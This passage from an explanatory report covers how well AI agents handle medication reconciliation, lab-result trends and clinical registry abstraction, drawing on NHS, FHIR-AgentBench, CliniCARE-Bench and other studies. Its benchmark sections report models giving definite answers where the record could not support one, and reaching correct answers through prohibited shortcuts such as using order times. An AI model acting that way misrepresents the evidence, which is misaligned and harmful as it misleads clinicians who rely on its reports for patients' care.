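The 54 potentially harmful discrepancies (38.6%) amount to about 36 for every 100 patients. Omissions were the most common type, but a wrong drug was more than twice as likely as an omission to be potentially harmful. An agent still can't rank discrepancies by type alone, because every type includes both harmless and harmful cases.

Any program that only read the chart would have missed some of the eight most serious cases. One woman kept her potassium tablets in a container labelled as her husband's painkiller, so the hospital ordered the painkiller for her. Two patients with bleeding in the gut kept taking their own diclofenac, which can cause such bleeding, without their physicians' knowledge. In another case, the physician ordered a blood-pressure drug based on an old volume of the patient's record, and an agent that relied on the same volume would have confirmed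 the mistaken order.

Newer studies report rates in the same broad range. *Unintended medication discrepancies across key stages of the in-hospital medication process* (Hermann, Amann and colleagues, 2026) found at least one unintended discrepancy at admission in 46.7% of 197 patients on seven wards in Munich in November 2023. *Unintentional medication discrepancies at care transitions* puts the share at 35% for critically ill older adults. *Impact of Partnered Pharmacist Medication Charting (PPMC) on Medication Discrepancies and Errors* (Atey, Peterson and colleagues, 2023) reports 61.4% under usual care in an Australian emergency department in 2020 and 2021. The patients and definitions differ too much to show a trend, but the problem clearly persists.

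The pharmacists in the Munich study also looked for signs of actual harm. They linked 37 of the 206 admission discrepancies to a change in the patient's condition, such as high blood pressure after an omitted tablet or falling oxygen levels after a missing inhaler.

### People also disagree about intent and harm

The reference answers for scoring an agent are weak both on how severe a discrepancy is and on whether it was intended. The three Toronto physicians agreed only modestly on severity before they discussed their ratings, with a kappa of 0.26 (0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement). When Atey and colleagues asked senior pharmacists and physicians to judge discrepancies from written case files, kappa was 0.22 for clinical risk and 0.25 for whether the discrepancy was intended.

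The low agreement on intent matters most for agents, because a panel with a case file works from much the same information as an agent with a chart. The Toronto researchers could ask the team that wrote the orders, but the Munich pharmacists had only records. They therefore excluded patients whose home medication remained unclear, and counted a change as intended when they couldn't agree, so their 46.7% may be too low.

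One test of a language model shows the same weakness in judging severity. *Detecting Clinical Discrepancies in Health Coaching Agents* (2026) describes a system that compares what people tell a health coach with their medical records. The system detected 84.4% of the discrepancies built into the test, but matched the intended severity exactly in only 28.0%. The results list three severity levels, and if the system chose among the same three, random guessing would have done slightly better. It came within one level in 81.5% of cases, but that is little reassurance if a hospital uses the rating to decide which discrepancies to leave out of a pharmacist's review.

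### A language model reviews real NHS records

The NHS study is the most informative test so far of whether a model can judge a patient's medication as a whole. Oliver Normand and colleagues, several of them at the UK government AI unit i.AI, had access to coded records for 2,125,549 adults in Cheshire and Merseyside. The records contained diagnoses, prescriptions, test results and hospital episodes, but no free-text notes. The task was medication review in primary care, which is broader than reconciliation. The model had to find any safety problem in a patient's treatment and propose what to do about it.

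The researchers drew 300 patients from a test set of 200,000. One hundred matched at least one of ten rules for dangerous prescribing, such as an anti-inflammatory painkiller for someone with a stomach ulcer. Another hundred matched none of the rules but resembled the first group in age, sex, number of prescriptions and recent contact with their practice. The last hundred came from the wider population without a rule match, and the model had flagged half of them. The researchers then removed 23 patients with poor data, leaving 277.

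The main model was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025. It received each patient's history in date order and answered in a single pass. It had no tools or drug reference and could not ask questions, so it was not an agent in the sense used here. Its instructions required a specific action and ruled out vague advice or a specialist referral alone.

An experienced clinician then reviewed every case with the model's answer in view. The clinician marked each reported problem as right or wrong, added any the model had missed, and judged the proposed intervention.

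| Result | Patients | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Problem present, and the model flagged the patient | 206 of 206 | 100% (sensitivity) |
| Problem present, and the model identified every problem correctly | 121 of 206 | 58.7% |
| Problem present, and every problem and the intervention were right | 71 of 206 | 34.5% |
| No problem present, and the model raised none | 59 of 71 | 83.1% (specificity) |
| Whole answer right, with or without a problem | 130 of 277 | 46.9% |

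The paper's headline figure of 46.9% includes the 59 patients for whom the right answer was to do nothing. Among patients who needed an intervention, the model gave a fully correct answer for about one in three. Most of its other answers were partly right. For 57 patients, the model reported both real and false problems, and for 28 it reported only real problems but missed at least one other. Among the 121 patients whose problems it identified correctly, its intervention was partly right for 46 and wrong for four.

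Normand and colleagues sorted the errors into 178 separate failures of five kinds.

| Class of failure | Number | Example | What the clinician wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too confident when information was missing | 51 | A patient on methotrexate also took naproxen, which can interact with it. The model advised pausing the methotrexate. | A call to the rheumatologist first, because a pause could bring back the disease |
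| Standard guideline, wrong patient | 49 | A frail 80-year-old woman had stopped four heart drugs nine months earlier. The model advised restarting all of them. | Acceptance that she had stopped them as part of end-of-life care |
| Misunderstanding of everyday practice | 30 | A woman had prescriptions for ramipril 2.5 mg and 1.25 mg. The model called this a duplicate and advised stopping the smaller tablet. | No change, since the intended dose of 3.75 mg requires both tablets |
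| Sound reasoning from a false fact | 25 | The model claimed that Monomil XL, a heart drug, contained clopidogrel. | The correct ingredient, isosorbide mononitrate |
| Right goal, unsafe route | 23 | The model advised a 76-year-old woman to stop amitriptyline immediately. | A gradual reduction over several weeks |

Only the 25 factual failures, 14% of the total, came from wrong medical knowledge. In the others, the model applied correct knowledge to a situation it had misjudged. Clearer instructions might not fix this. The model's instructions already explained that two prescriptions for one drug are often a way to reach the right dose, and that very frail patients may not need preventive drugs, but it still made both mistakes.

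Sometimes the context the model missed was in the data. One man's record listed two similar blood-pressure drugs, with a comment that he should take ramipril only until quinapril was back in stock. The model still flagged him as taking both. Letting an agent search more of the record would help only if it also weighed such comments correctly.

A clinician estimated how much harm the faulty advice would have done if somebody had followed it without checking. About 48% of failures would have done no harm, 44% mild harm and 7.5% moderate harm. In one case that could have done severe harm, the model advised stopping verapamil immediately without considering that the drug might be controlling the patient's heart rate. Most of these patients were taking long-term drugs at home, and the same kinds of error could do more harm on a hospital ward.

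The detection figures are probably too favourable. A single clinician judged all the cases after seeing the model's answers, which invites automation bias. When the researchers ran the model ten times on each patient, it repeated its original result 96.4% of the time for patients it had first flagged, but only 62.9% of the time for those it had not. From these rates they calculated that the model should have agreed with the clinician on whether a problem existed in at most 87.8% of cases. The observed agreement was 95.7%, which suggests that the clinician tended to favour the answer the model had given.

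However, a newer model might do better. The secure data environment could not run the largest models then available, and models have improved considerably since August 2025. A newer one could probably identify what Monomil XL contains, but it still could not detect a hospital's insulin prescription that was missing from the record.

### Why noticing a problem is so much easier

The two scores required very different amounts of work from the model. To get credit for detection, it had to flag a patient who had at least one problem, and 74% of patients in the sample had at least one. To get credit for the whole answer, it had to find every problem, add no false ones and propose a safe plan. If a patient has three problems and a model has an independent 80% chance of recognising each, it will notice at least one 99% of the time but all three only 51% of the time.

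A model can get credit for detecting a problem it missed. In 52 patients, the clinician confirmed that a prescribing rule had identified a real problem. The model flagged all 52 patients, but in nine of them it warned about something else and missed the problem the rule had found.

The two tasks also need different information. Recognizing an interaction between naproxen and methotrexate takes textbook knowledge and the prescription list. Deciding what to do about it depends on why the specialist chose methotrexate, how active the disease is and what the patient would accept, and coded records contain little of this. The model did worst with complex patients, who have the most to reconcile. On a score from 0 to 1 that combined problems and interventions, it averaged 0.83 for patients on up to four drugs and 0.65 for those on 15 or more.

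High sensitivity is therefore a reason to let a model point at patients, and a poor reason to let it change their treatment.

### Asking instead of resolving

When an agent runs out of evidence, it could stop, report the discrepancy and ask the person who can answer. The best support for this comes from pharmacists' work in the Australian emergency department, where 61.4% of patients under usual care had at least one medication error. The share was 49.4% when a pharmacist prepared an accurate list before the physician wrote the orders, and 3.5% when the pharmacist also discussed the list with the physician and they agreed on a treatment plan.

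The conversation probably produced much of the result, as in the similar study of children, but the size of its effect is uncertain. Staff assigned patients to the three groups by risk, ward and workload, not at random. The study also excluded 40% of the patients in the discussion group because no ward pharmacist later checked their medication, compared with fewer than 5% in each other group.

Whether an agent saves any work depends on how well it words its question. "Review anticoagulation" would leave the surgeon to find out what is wrong. The agent would do better to write that the man stopped apixaban before his hip replacement, that his chart contains no restart date or other anticoagulant, and that the surgeon needs to choose a restart date today. Normand and colleagues had good reason to forbid vague referrals, but they acknowledge that their instructions may have encouraged overconfidence.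 They recommend that future systems be able to request more information.

Asking questions would not prevent every kind of error. In 54 of the 178 failures, about 30%, the model acted when it should first have gathered information. The model was wrong about Monomil XL, but it probably would not have asked about the drug because it showed no uncertainty. An automatic lookup in a drug database would catch that error without interrupting anyone.

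Every question also takes a clinician's time, and many will be unnecessary. Kovačević and colleagues found about 2.4 discrepancies per patient. At that rate, an agent on a service that admits 20 patients a day would ask 48 questions a day, about 13 of them about discrepancies the physician intended. The share of intentional discrepancies can be higher at discharge, because hospitals change treatment on purpose. In *Medication reconciliation on discharge in a tertiary care Riyadh Hospital*, 73.4% of 237 discrepancies were intentional. Clinicians who dismiss three out of four alerts soon learn to dismiss them without reading, and may then miss a serious error such as daily methotrexate.

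Accurate alerts can overwhelm people too. Normand and colleagues estimated that their model would flag 46.3% of the population and that about 90% of those flags would identify a real problem. A practice with 10,000 adult patients would get about 4,600 flags, and if a pharmacist spent ten minutes on each, the first pass would take about 770 hours. Because the model often changed its answer on unchanged records, a repeat review would flag many patients it had previously passed. Any such system would at least need to track what a clinician has already considered and dismissed.

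At the other extreme, the eight fixed prescribing rules that the researchers could validate applied to about 0.14% of patients at any one time, or 14 in the same practice. The clinician still rejected 22 of the 73 rule-based warnings reviewed, and the rejection rate varied widely by rule. The clinician upheld all 15 warnings about two clearly dangerous combinations, but only five of the ten about missing liver tests in patients on methotrexate.

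A hospital could therefore let an agent interrupt people only for a short list of dangerous drugs and situations, and save its other questions for a pharmacist to review once a day. In Munich, 53 of the 206 admission discrepancies involved drugs on published high-risk lists, so this rule would have cut interruptions by about three quarters. But drugs for asthma and similar lung diseases were the group most often involved at admission, and nine of those errors preceded a fall in the patient's oxygen level. If the hospital's list left out inhalers, questions about those errors would have waited for the daily review.

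## What must an agent get right to read a patient's lab results over time?

Lab results are harder to interpret as a series than individually. Each result is a number with a unit and a time, and unlike an entry on a medication list, it doesn't need to be checked with the patient. But to judge whether a patient's kidneys are getting worse, an agent has to collect results that several laboratories filed in different ways, make them comparable, and choose the earlier value from which to measure the change. A mistake at any of these steps can produce a trend that looks clean but is wrong.

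Suppose a 68-year-old man comes into hospital with pneumonia at 08:00 on 5 October. His creatinine is 1.0 mg/dL. At 20:00 the next day, 36 hours later, it is 119 µmol/L. Dividing µmol/L by 88.4 gives mg/dL, so the new value is about 1.35 mg/dL, a rise of 0.35.

The usual criteria for acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, come from KDIGO, an international group that writes kidney guidelines. Creatinine must rise by at least 0.3 mg/dL within 48 hours, or to at least 1.5 times the baseline within seven days, according to *LLM-Guided ODE Discovery and Parameter Inference from Small-Cohort Aggregate Data* (2026). The man meets the 48-hour criterion but is well short of 1.5 times his admission value, so the finding depends on a single unit conversion. An agent that drops the µmol/L result has only one value and cannot report a change. An agent that reads it as 119 mg/dL may discard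 it as a typing error, because no living patient could have a value that high.

His record contains six creatinine entries, and most of them invite a mistake.

| Sample taken | Result as filed | Where it is | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 February | 0.8 mg/dL | Scanned letter from his family doctor | The agent searches only structured results |
| 12 May | 1.1 mg/dL | Hospital laboratory | None |
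| 12 May | 1.1 mg/dL | Copy from a regional exchange network | The agent counts one test twice |
| 5 October, 08:00 | 1.6 mg/dL, withdrawn after a sample mix-up | Hospital laboratory | The agent uses the withdrawn value |
| 5 October, 08:00 | 1.0 mg/dL | Hospital laboratory, corrected result | The agent treats it as a second test |
| 6 October, 20:00 | 119 µmol/L | Partner hospital's laboratory | The agent drops or misreads the unit |

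### Finding every result

The valsartan search earlier in this report used LOINC code 2160-0, which would miss the most important result here. LOINC gives one test different codes when laboratories report it in different kinds of unit, so creatinine in mg/dL is 2160-0 and creatinine in µmol/L is 14682-9. An agent that searches only for 2160-0 gets a normal admission value and no sign that a later result exists.

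Searching by name can instead include results from the wrong test. *FHIR-AgentBench* (Lee, Bach and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 2,931 questions about real, de-identified patient records. To count a patient's haemoglobin tests since a certain month, the agent matched the word "hemoglobin" and found three, but one was a different measurement with the same word in its name. In another case, the agent searched for a patient's respiratory rate under a LOINC code and found nothing, because the data used a local code. A hospital can avoid both errors by having its laboratory staff keep a list of every code in use for each test and having the agent's search tool apply that list automatically.

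Agents also search the wrong part of the record. One agent was asked how many times staff had recorded a patient's ostomy output (fluid from a surgical opening in the gut). It searched the procedures, found no match and answered 0. The record held 68 measurements, filed as observations alongside the laboratory results.

An agent can also miss results when a patient's history is long, because a FHIR server usually returns a long list in pages, each with a link to the next. If the agent reads only the first page, it may get the latest 50 of 300 results, and a ten-year decline will look like two stable years. Software that cuts off long responses, as in the test by Liu and colleagues, can have the same effect. Even if the agent reads every page, a search for laboratory results will not return the February value in the man's scanned letter.

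### Making the results comparable

After collecting the results, the agent has to convert them to the same units and remove duplicates. Two entries with the same collection time and value are probably one test, but copies can differ slightly in their time stamps or rounding. The laboratory's sample number is a more reliable way to spot duplicates, if the copy still includes it.

FHIR also gives each result a status, such as preliminary, final, corrected or entered in error. An agent that ignores the status may take the withdrawn 1.6 mg/dL as the man's admission value. It would then report that his creatinine had fallen from 1.6 to 1.35 and that his kidneys were recovering.

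A change of laboratory method can also create an apparent trend. Laboratories commonly measure creatinine by one of two methods, and the older one, the Jaffe method, also reacts with some other substances in the blood. If a laboratory switches methods, all its patients' results may shift slightly on the same day. Reference ranges can also differ between laboratories. One might flag creatinine as high above 1.2 mg/dL and another above 1.3, so an agent that follows the flags instead of the numbers can report a change when the patient has only changed laboratories.

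### Choosing a baseline

The percentage rise in a lab value depends on the baseline it is compared with, and researchers choose baselines differently. *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), built largely at the data company Scale AI, tests agents on retrospective chart audits. Its baseline for creatinine is the lowest value from 3 to 12 months before admission. If there is none, the benchmark uses the admission value, and failing that an estimate from a formula. *A Method for Characterizing Disease Progression from Acute Kidney Injury* (2025), which used records from a New York hospital, starts with the median of all values from 365 to 7 days before the visit.

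| Baseline for the man with pneumonia | Value | Rise to 1.35 mg/dL |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest value, 3 to 12 months before admission | 0.8 mg/dL | 69% |
| Median, 365 to 7 days before admission | 0.95 mg/dL | 42% |
| Value at admission | 1.0 mg/dL | 35% |

The New York study would have left him out because it required a rise of at least 50%. He does have a kidney injury under the rule in CliniCARE-Bench, but the agent can detect it only if it finds the February value in the scanned letter. Without that value, his lowest earlier result is 1.1 mg/dL and the rise is 0.25 mg/dL, which meets neither threshold. If the agent counts the duplicated May test twice, the median goes up to 1.1 mg/dL and the rise under the New York rule shrinks from 42% to 23%.

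The CliniCARE-Bench rule has a weakness too, because it applies the 0.3 mg/dL threshold to a baseline that may be a year old. A patient who had 0.8 in February and 1.1 from arrival onward would count as having a new injury, although nothing changed in hospital. The rule's exception for patients with unstable earlier values would exclude some of these cases. An agent should therefore report the baseline it used and its date, and the hospital should choose the rule in advance instead of leaving it to the model.

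### When a change is more than noise

Creatinine varies a little from day to day even in a person whose kidneys are stable, and the measurement itself isn't perfectly repeatable. The reference change value is the smallest percentage difference between two results that this ordinary variation is unlikely to explain:

RCV = √2 × 1.96 × √(CVa² + CVi²)

CVa is the analytical variation, the spread of results when a laboratory measures one sample many times. CVi is the biological variation within one stable person. Both are percentages of the average. The formula includes √2 because both results vary, and 1.96 sets the limit so that random variation alone would exceed it only 5% of the time. With 2% analytical and 5% biological variation, the square root of 4 + 25 is about 5.4, and the limit is about 15%. A 10% rise, from 1.0 to 1.1 mg/dL, may be noise, but the man's 35% rise is very unlikely to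 be.

The limit depends on the values used in the formula. *Moving percentage of failed delta checks*, a study of laboratory quality control, used 2.58 instead of 1.96 to keep false alarms to 1%, and got a limit of 19% for creatinine. In *Evaluation of Serum Creatinine Levels with Reference Change Value*, Cinpolat, Alkan and colleagues (2023) followed 47 patients on colistin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys. They were looking only for rises, so they used 1.64, which would lower the limit to about 12% in the simple formula above. Biological variation also differs between groups of people. *24-hour Serum Creatinine Variation Associates with Short- and Long-Term All-Cause Mortality* cites a range of 4.7% to 8.9%, and using 8.9% would raise the limit to about 25%.

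Many laboratories also report the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), a measure of how fast the kidneys filter blood. They calculate it from creatinine, so it has the same noise. Thöni, Keller and colleagues (2022), in *Biological variation and reference change value of the estimated glomerular filtration rate*, pooled studies of creatinine variation to derive a separate limit for eGFR.

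An agent shouldn't use the reference change value to filter every result, because the formula compares two results and can miss a slow change. If a woman's creatinine is 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 mg/dL in four successive years, an agent that compares only neighbouring values would dismiss each rise of 10% or less as noise, even though the total rise is 30%.

The 24-hour creatinine study found that even very small rises were associated with higher mortality among hospital inpatients, but not outpatients. It describes a change of 0.2 mg/dL or 20% as clinically meaningful. These findings are compatible with the formula because a 10% rise can predict more deaths across thousands of inpatients and still be random variation in any one of them.

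### Gaps and clusters carry information

Physicians often order blood tests because they are worried about a patient, so results cluster around illness. A healthy man may have his creatinine measured once a year for five years and then eight times in a week when he is in hospital with pneumonia. The simple average of those 13 results mostly reflects the week in hospital, and a line fitted through them will slope towards that week's values. An agent can reduce this distortion by analysing hospital and outpatient results separately, or by taking one value per month.

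A clinician's decision to order a test is also evidence. Lactate rises when tissues lack oxygen, so a clinician who ordered a lactate test at three in the morning was probably concerned about the patient, even if the result was normal. A gap between tests is harder to interpret, because the patient may have been well, been tested at another hospital or stopped coming to appointments. An agent that fills the gap with a straight line or the last normal value assumes the patient was well.

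Laboratory results are sparse even in intensive care. *CLIR-Bench* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a test built from 500 intensive-care stays in MIMIC-IV, the public database behind the MIRA cases. On a common time grid, about 20% of the cells for vital signs were empty, compared with 90% for laboratory tests. In one task, models must judge whether the available measurements are sufficient to answer a question. Kimi 2.6 did best on this task, with 73% correct, while the model with the highest overall score got only 45%.

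### Look-ahead error

Hospitals usually test an agent on old records first, and these include entries made after the date the agent is asked about. A look-ahead error occurs when a retrospective analysis uses results that were not yet available on that date. Suppose an agent has to say whether the man with pneumonia had a kidney injury at midnight on 6 October. If it also reads the discharge summary, which was written a week later and would not yet exist on a live ward, it may find the diagnosis there and answer correctly without looking at his creatinine.

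The error can be hard to notice when it is part of a baseline rule. For patients with no earlier results, the New York study used the lowest creatinine of the whole visit as the baseline. This is reasonable for labeling old cases, but the lowest value may come on the last day, after the kidneys have recovered. An agent that applies the rule to a live record may not have that value yet, so it will miss some injuries that it would have found in the retrospective test.

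An agent must also distinguish the time when the nurse took the blood from the time when the laboratory released the result. Suppose a sample taken at 20:00 showed worsening kidney function, but the result came back at 21:30. A physician who prescribed a kidney-damaging drug at 20:45 could not have known about the change, so an audit that used the collection time would blame the physician unfairly. Similar confusion about when events happened affects registry work.

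To prevent look-ahead error, the test software must hide everything the hospital received after the chosen moment, including notes, corrections and diagnosis codes. Nie and colleagues do this for their forecasting questions by cutting the record at a fixed time and taking the answers only from later data. Telling the model to ignore later results is a weaker safeguard, because those results are still in its input.

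### Relating the change to treatment, and admitting what is missing

Suppose the man's physician started vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys, on the morning of 5 October. She also ordered a CT scan with contrast dye at 09:00 that day, and radiology performed it at 14:00 on 6 October. An agent that uses the order time will place the scan 35 hours before the blood sample that showed raised creatinine, and may blame the dye. The scan was only six hours before the sample, and creatinine usually takes a day or more to rise after contrast damage. The pneumonia, the dehydration and the vancomycin are all more likely causes, but the lab results alone are not enough to tell which is responsible.

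One of the 25 scenarios in CliniCARE-Bench is very close to this case. The agent has to say whether an intensive-care patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours after a CT scan. It must describe any injury as following the scan, without claiming that the contrast caused it. It can answer yes, no, "lack of data" or "medically ambiguous". One sufficiently raised creatinine in the window is enough for a yes, but a no requires at least two results, since a single normal value may come before the peak. An agent that counted a duplicate as a second test would give false reassurance. If the record doesn't settle when the scan took place, the right answer is "lack of data". The thresholds don't apply to a patient on long-term dialysis, because dialysis also lowers creatinine.

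On 750 MIMIC-IV cases covering all 25 scenarios, 16 systems chose the correct one of the four answers 65.3% to 76.1% of the time. When the question couldn't be answered from the record, they still gave a definite yes or no in 21% to 55% of cases. They made the opposite mistake less often, declining to answer in 7% to 17% of cases where the question could be answered from the record.

One example is a patient with liver disease who had fluid in his abdomen that nobody had sampled, so the record could neither confirm nor exclude an infection there. Thirteen of the 16 systems gave a definite answer about what had caused his confusion, and seven claimed that infection had been excluded. GPT-5.6 Sol noted that the test was missing but still answered "no".

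Chatrath and colleagues also checked whether each correct answer came from an acceptable investigation. They prohibited shortcuts such as treating an order time as the time of a procedure. When they removed correct answers that relied on these shortcuts, accuracy fell by 4.8 to 14.8 percentage points, depending on the system. A clinician who sees only the final answer can't tell whether the system used such a shortcut.

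The reference answers call for some caution because three AI models voted on each case and clinicians reviewed only a sample, with access to the models' reports. The clinicians agreed with the reference in 64 of the 70 cases they reviewed. GPT-5.5 was one of the three voters and also ranked first, so its small lead is weak evidence that it performs better than the other models. The overall average is also a poor guide to performance on any single laboratory task. Scores ranged from 23% to 90% on whether diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, had resolved, though that task had only 30 cases.

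An agent's report on the man with pneumonia should therefore do more than note that his creatinine is rising. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) gives its top mark for trends only to answers that include the direction and, where the data allow, the size and clinical significance. A useful report would state that creatinine rose from 1.0 to 1.35 mg/dL in 36 hours, that this meets the KDIGO criterion, that he is receiving vancomycin, and that the record has no result after 20:00 on 6 October. It should also list what the agent didn't search, such as scanned letters.

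Normal results require the same caution. Creatinine typically stays within the normal range until the kidneys have lost more than half of their filtering capacity, according to *Causal-Transformer with Adaptive Mutation-Locking for Early Prediction of Acute Kidney Injury* (2026), so an agent can correctly report "no rise" for a patient whose kidneys are already failing.

### Calculating in text or in code

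A language model can calculate a change in lab results within its answer, generating each digit the way it generates words, or it can write a short program, run it and report the output. The program does the arithmetic exactly and can go through thousands of results without skipping any.

FHIR-AgentBench compared ways for an AI agent to retrieve patient records. Lee and colleagues, from the Korean university KAIST, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the health-technology company Verily, matched questions that clinicians had helped to write to MIMIC-IV records in FHIR format. A patient had about 9,000 FHIR resources on average, or roughly 3 million tokens (word fragments). The researchers allowed a model to read only 32,000 tokens at once, so the agent had to select which resources to read. In one design the agent wrote its own FHIR searches, while in the others it used a simpler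 tool that fetched every resource of a chosen type, such as all observations. Some agents had to retrieve everything in one pass, and others could search repeatedly. The results are for OpenAI's o4-mini.

| Strategy | Precision of retrieval | Recall of retrieval | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass, own searches | 46% | 43% | 25% |
| One pass, fetch all of a type | 41% | 58% | 22% |
| One pass, fetch all of a type, code | 41% | 58% | 33% |
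| Repeated searches, fetch all of a type | 33% | 71% | 20% |
| Repeated searches, fetch all of a type, code | 35% | 68% | 50% |

Searching repeatedly helped the agent find more of the relevant data, but its answers improved only when it could also run code. Code greatly improved accuracy on questions about observations, which include laboratory results, vital signs and fluid measurements. With repeated searches, the agent answered 0.7% of these questions correctly without code and 36.8% with it. Only about 2% of the observations it fetched were relevant, so without code it had to pick a few numbers out of a very long text.

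These figures overstate how much code helps with arithmetic alone, because a program could work on all the retrieved data, whereas the model working in text was probably limited to what fit in its 32,000 tokens. Code also lowered accuracy on some simple questions. The share of correct answers about hospital visits fell from 89% to 79%, partly because some programs counted outpatient appointments as hospital stays.

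For about 24% of the questions, the correct answer was that there was no matching data. The agent that searched repeatedly gave this answer 9% of the time without code and 74% of the time with code. A program that finds no matching entries returns an empty list, which is harder to misread than thousands of lines of text.

The other models in the test, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3 and Llama 3.3, scored between 44% and 47% with the best strategy. All four are now old, and newer ones would probably do better. The test is also weaker evidence about trends than its size suggests, since 80% of its questions needed no more than two resources. The answer to most of them is a single value or date.

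Exact arithmetic still gives wrong answers when the inputs are wrong. The agent that miscounted the haemoglobin tests used code, which correctly counted the wrong entries. A program that subtracts 1.0 from 119 will report a rise of 118 without warning that the two results are in different units. A fixed function, written and tested once, is safer. It rejects any result without a unit, converts the rest to a common unit, removes withdrawn values and applies the hospital's baseline rule. The model then only has to call the function and explain the output.

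Medical scores are also better calculated with a fixed formula, which gives the same score for the same inputs after every model update. In *Performance of GPT-based large language models in hepatocellular carcinoma stratification*, several GPT versions calculated liver-function scores from patients' data. Their accuracy varied with the version and the length of the instructions, and newer versions were not always more accurate.

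### How well models recognise a trend

There is little direct evidence on whether language models read laboratory trends correctly. The closest studies use intensive-care records that cover days, and they mix laboratory results with vital signs. Researchers have paid much less attention to slow changes over years of outpatient tests, where an agent might save a physician the most scrolling. Other work on laboratory medicine doesn't test whether models can find the relevant results. For example, Ulutaş and Pekmezci (2026), in *Laboratory Medicine Decision Support*, compared ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 on 100 written case descriptions in which somebody had already selected the relevant facts.

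CLIR-Bench comes closer, with 6,600 four-option multiple-choice questions covering creatinine, lactate, white blood cells and several vital signs. The best model, GPT-5.4 mini, answered 50% correctly, against 25% for guessing. It also did best on questions about the pattern of a trend within a given period, with 35%. Yet it scored 93% at choosing the right overall summary of a patient's condition. Nie and colleagues suggest that models do well on such tasks because the wording and general medical knowledge give clues to the answer. A convincing summary is therefore weak evidence that the model has read the numbers correctly.

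The 35% is uncertain. All the published scores for GPT-5.4 mini are multiples of one sixtieth, which suggests that it answered 60 questions per task. If so, 35% means 21 correct answers, with a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way, and the model may have done no better than guessing. GPT-5.4 mini is also a small model, and the study did not include the strongest models available in 2026.

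The researchers also edited the measurements that determined the correct answer, and the models changed their answers accordingly in fewer than 1.2% of cases. The models in this part of the study were mostly scoring close to chance, so the result is weak evidence about better ones. But the method is useful and easy for a hospital to copy. The hospital could change the man's second creatinine from 119 to 90 µmol/L in a test record and check that the agent no longer reports a kidney injury.

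Training a model on laboratory series seems to help. *Large language models forecast patient health trajectories enabling digital twins* describes DT-GPT, a language model further trained to predict patients' future results. It outperformed the general model Qwen3-32B by about 20% on data from lung cancer, intensive care and Alzheimer's disease. It followed overall trends well but was no better than chance at predicting critically low haemoglobin, probably because only 1.2% of cases had it. An agent with a good average score on trends can therefore still miss rare values that need action the same day.

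### An agent that reads its own earlier conclusions

An agent that checks a patient every day will often find its own previous assessment in the record. Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, tested how this affects its judgement. They took 2,000 intensive-care patients from MIMIC-IV, half of whom later needed a ventilator, and had a model estimate the risk of ventilation in the next 24 hours several times during each stay. To avoid look-ahead error, they used only data from before ventilation started. The model made each estimate twice, once from the current data alone and once with its previous assessment included.

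Showing the model its earlier assessment moved its estimate further from what happened in 46.2% of cases and closer in 30.3%. In a separate experiment, Zeng and Zhang kept the patient's data the same and changed only the earlier estimate shown to the model. Raising that estimate from 10% to 90% raised the new estimate by 26 percentage points. Strong signs of worsening raised the model's estimate by 45 points on average, while equally strong signs of improvement lowered it by only 26. Part of that difference arises because a low estimate has more room to rise than to fall, but an imbalance remained after Zeng and Zhang corrected for this.

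The main model, Qwen3-8B, was poor at the task to begin with, scoring 0.545 at ranking patients by risk, where 0.5 is chance. Seven other models with 4 to 32 billion parameters showed the same tendency to varying degrees, but the study did not test the much larger models a hospital would probably use. The evidence was mainly respiratory, so the size of the effect for creatinine is unknown.

Instructions to look at the new evidence first, or to avoid relying on the old estimate, did not solve the problem. A simple precaution for laboratory trends is to have the agent recalculate the whole series from the original results each time and see yesterday's conclusion only after it has written today's. If the agent dismissed 119 µmol/L as a typing error on Monday, it would then have another chance to get the unit right on Tuesday.

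## How accurate are agents at filling in clinical registries?

Accuracy depends mainly on which registry field is being filled in. Matheson and colleagues gave language models the charts of 25 patients and compared their answers with those of trained abstractors for the American College of Cardiology's registry of heart catheterisations and stents. The models matched the abstractors on date of birth in every chart, but on time of arrival at the hospital in only five. For creatinine, they matched 91% of the time on the value before the procedure and 80% of the time on the value after it.

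### How people fill in a registry

An abstractor first finds the eligible cases, usually by procedure or diagnosis code. Quality measures require the same kind of chart work. For SEP-1, a Medicare measure of how well hospitals treat sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), a US hospital samples at least 20 eligible inpatients a month. At UC San Diego Health, analysts from an outside company then work through the measure's 63 steps for each chart, nurses on the hospital's quality team review the result, and a physician makes the final check, according to *Large Language Models for More Efficient Reporting of Hospital Quality Measures* (Boussina, Krishnamoorthy and colleagues, 2024).

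Abstractors spend most of their effort applying written definitions. A patient may say he had a heart attack in 2015, and his ECG may suggest an old scar, but the abstractor still has to decide whether this meets the registry's definition of a previous heart attack. Abstractors take doubtful cases to a colleague or a specialist. In *RadOnc-GPT*, a Mayo Clinic study (Holmes, Hao and colleagues, 2025), an abstractor with more than 15 years' experience met weekly with a surgical oncologist to discuss unclear cases from one set of head and neck cancer records.

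The hospital then submits the answers, and an auditor may check some of them. In *Why AI-Assisted 100% Registry Review Is Essential for Clinical Data Integrity*, Dover (2026) argues that audits of 10% samples distort hospital rankings. Dover runs Carta Healthcare, which sells software for checking every case, but arithmetic supports part of his argument. If 5 of a hospital's 300 charts contain a serious error, a random sample of 30 will miss all five about 59% of the time. But if someone misreads a definition in every chart, even a small sample will reveal it.

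The process is expensive. Boussina and colleagues cite an estimate that quality reporting at a single US hospital took more than $5 million and 100,000 hours of work in 2022. Cancer registries also lack staff. Every US hospital that treats cancer must report to its state registry, but Carta Healthcare (2026) counted fewer than 6,000 certified registrars worldwide in a July press release for its cancer registry software.

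### What the answers are used for

Registries and quality measures are used for public quality reporting, comparisons between hospitals, and research, and some also affect payment. SEP-1 was due in 2026 to enter Medicare's value-based purchasing programme, which adjusts hospital payments for quality. More than 1,600 US hospitals contribute to the catheterisation registry, so each can compare its results with the others'. ACC's *NCDR Research at AHA 2025* (2025) describes a model that predicts complications after a procedure to close off a small pouch in the heart. Researchers developed it on 57,192 procedures from one registry and tested it on another 24,511.

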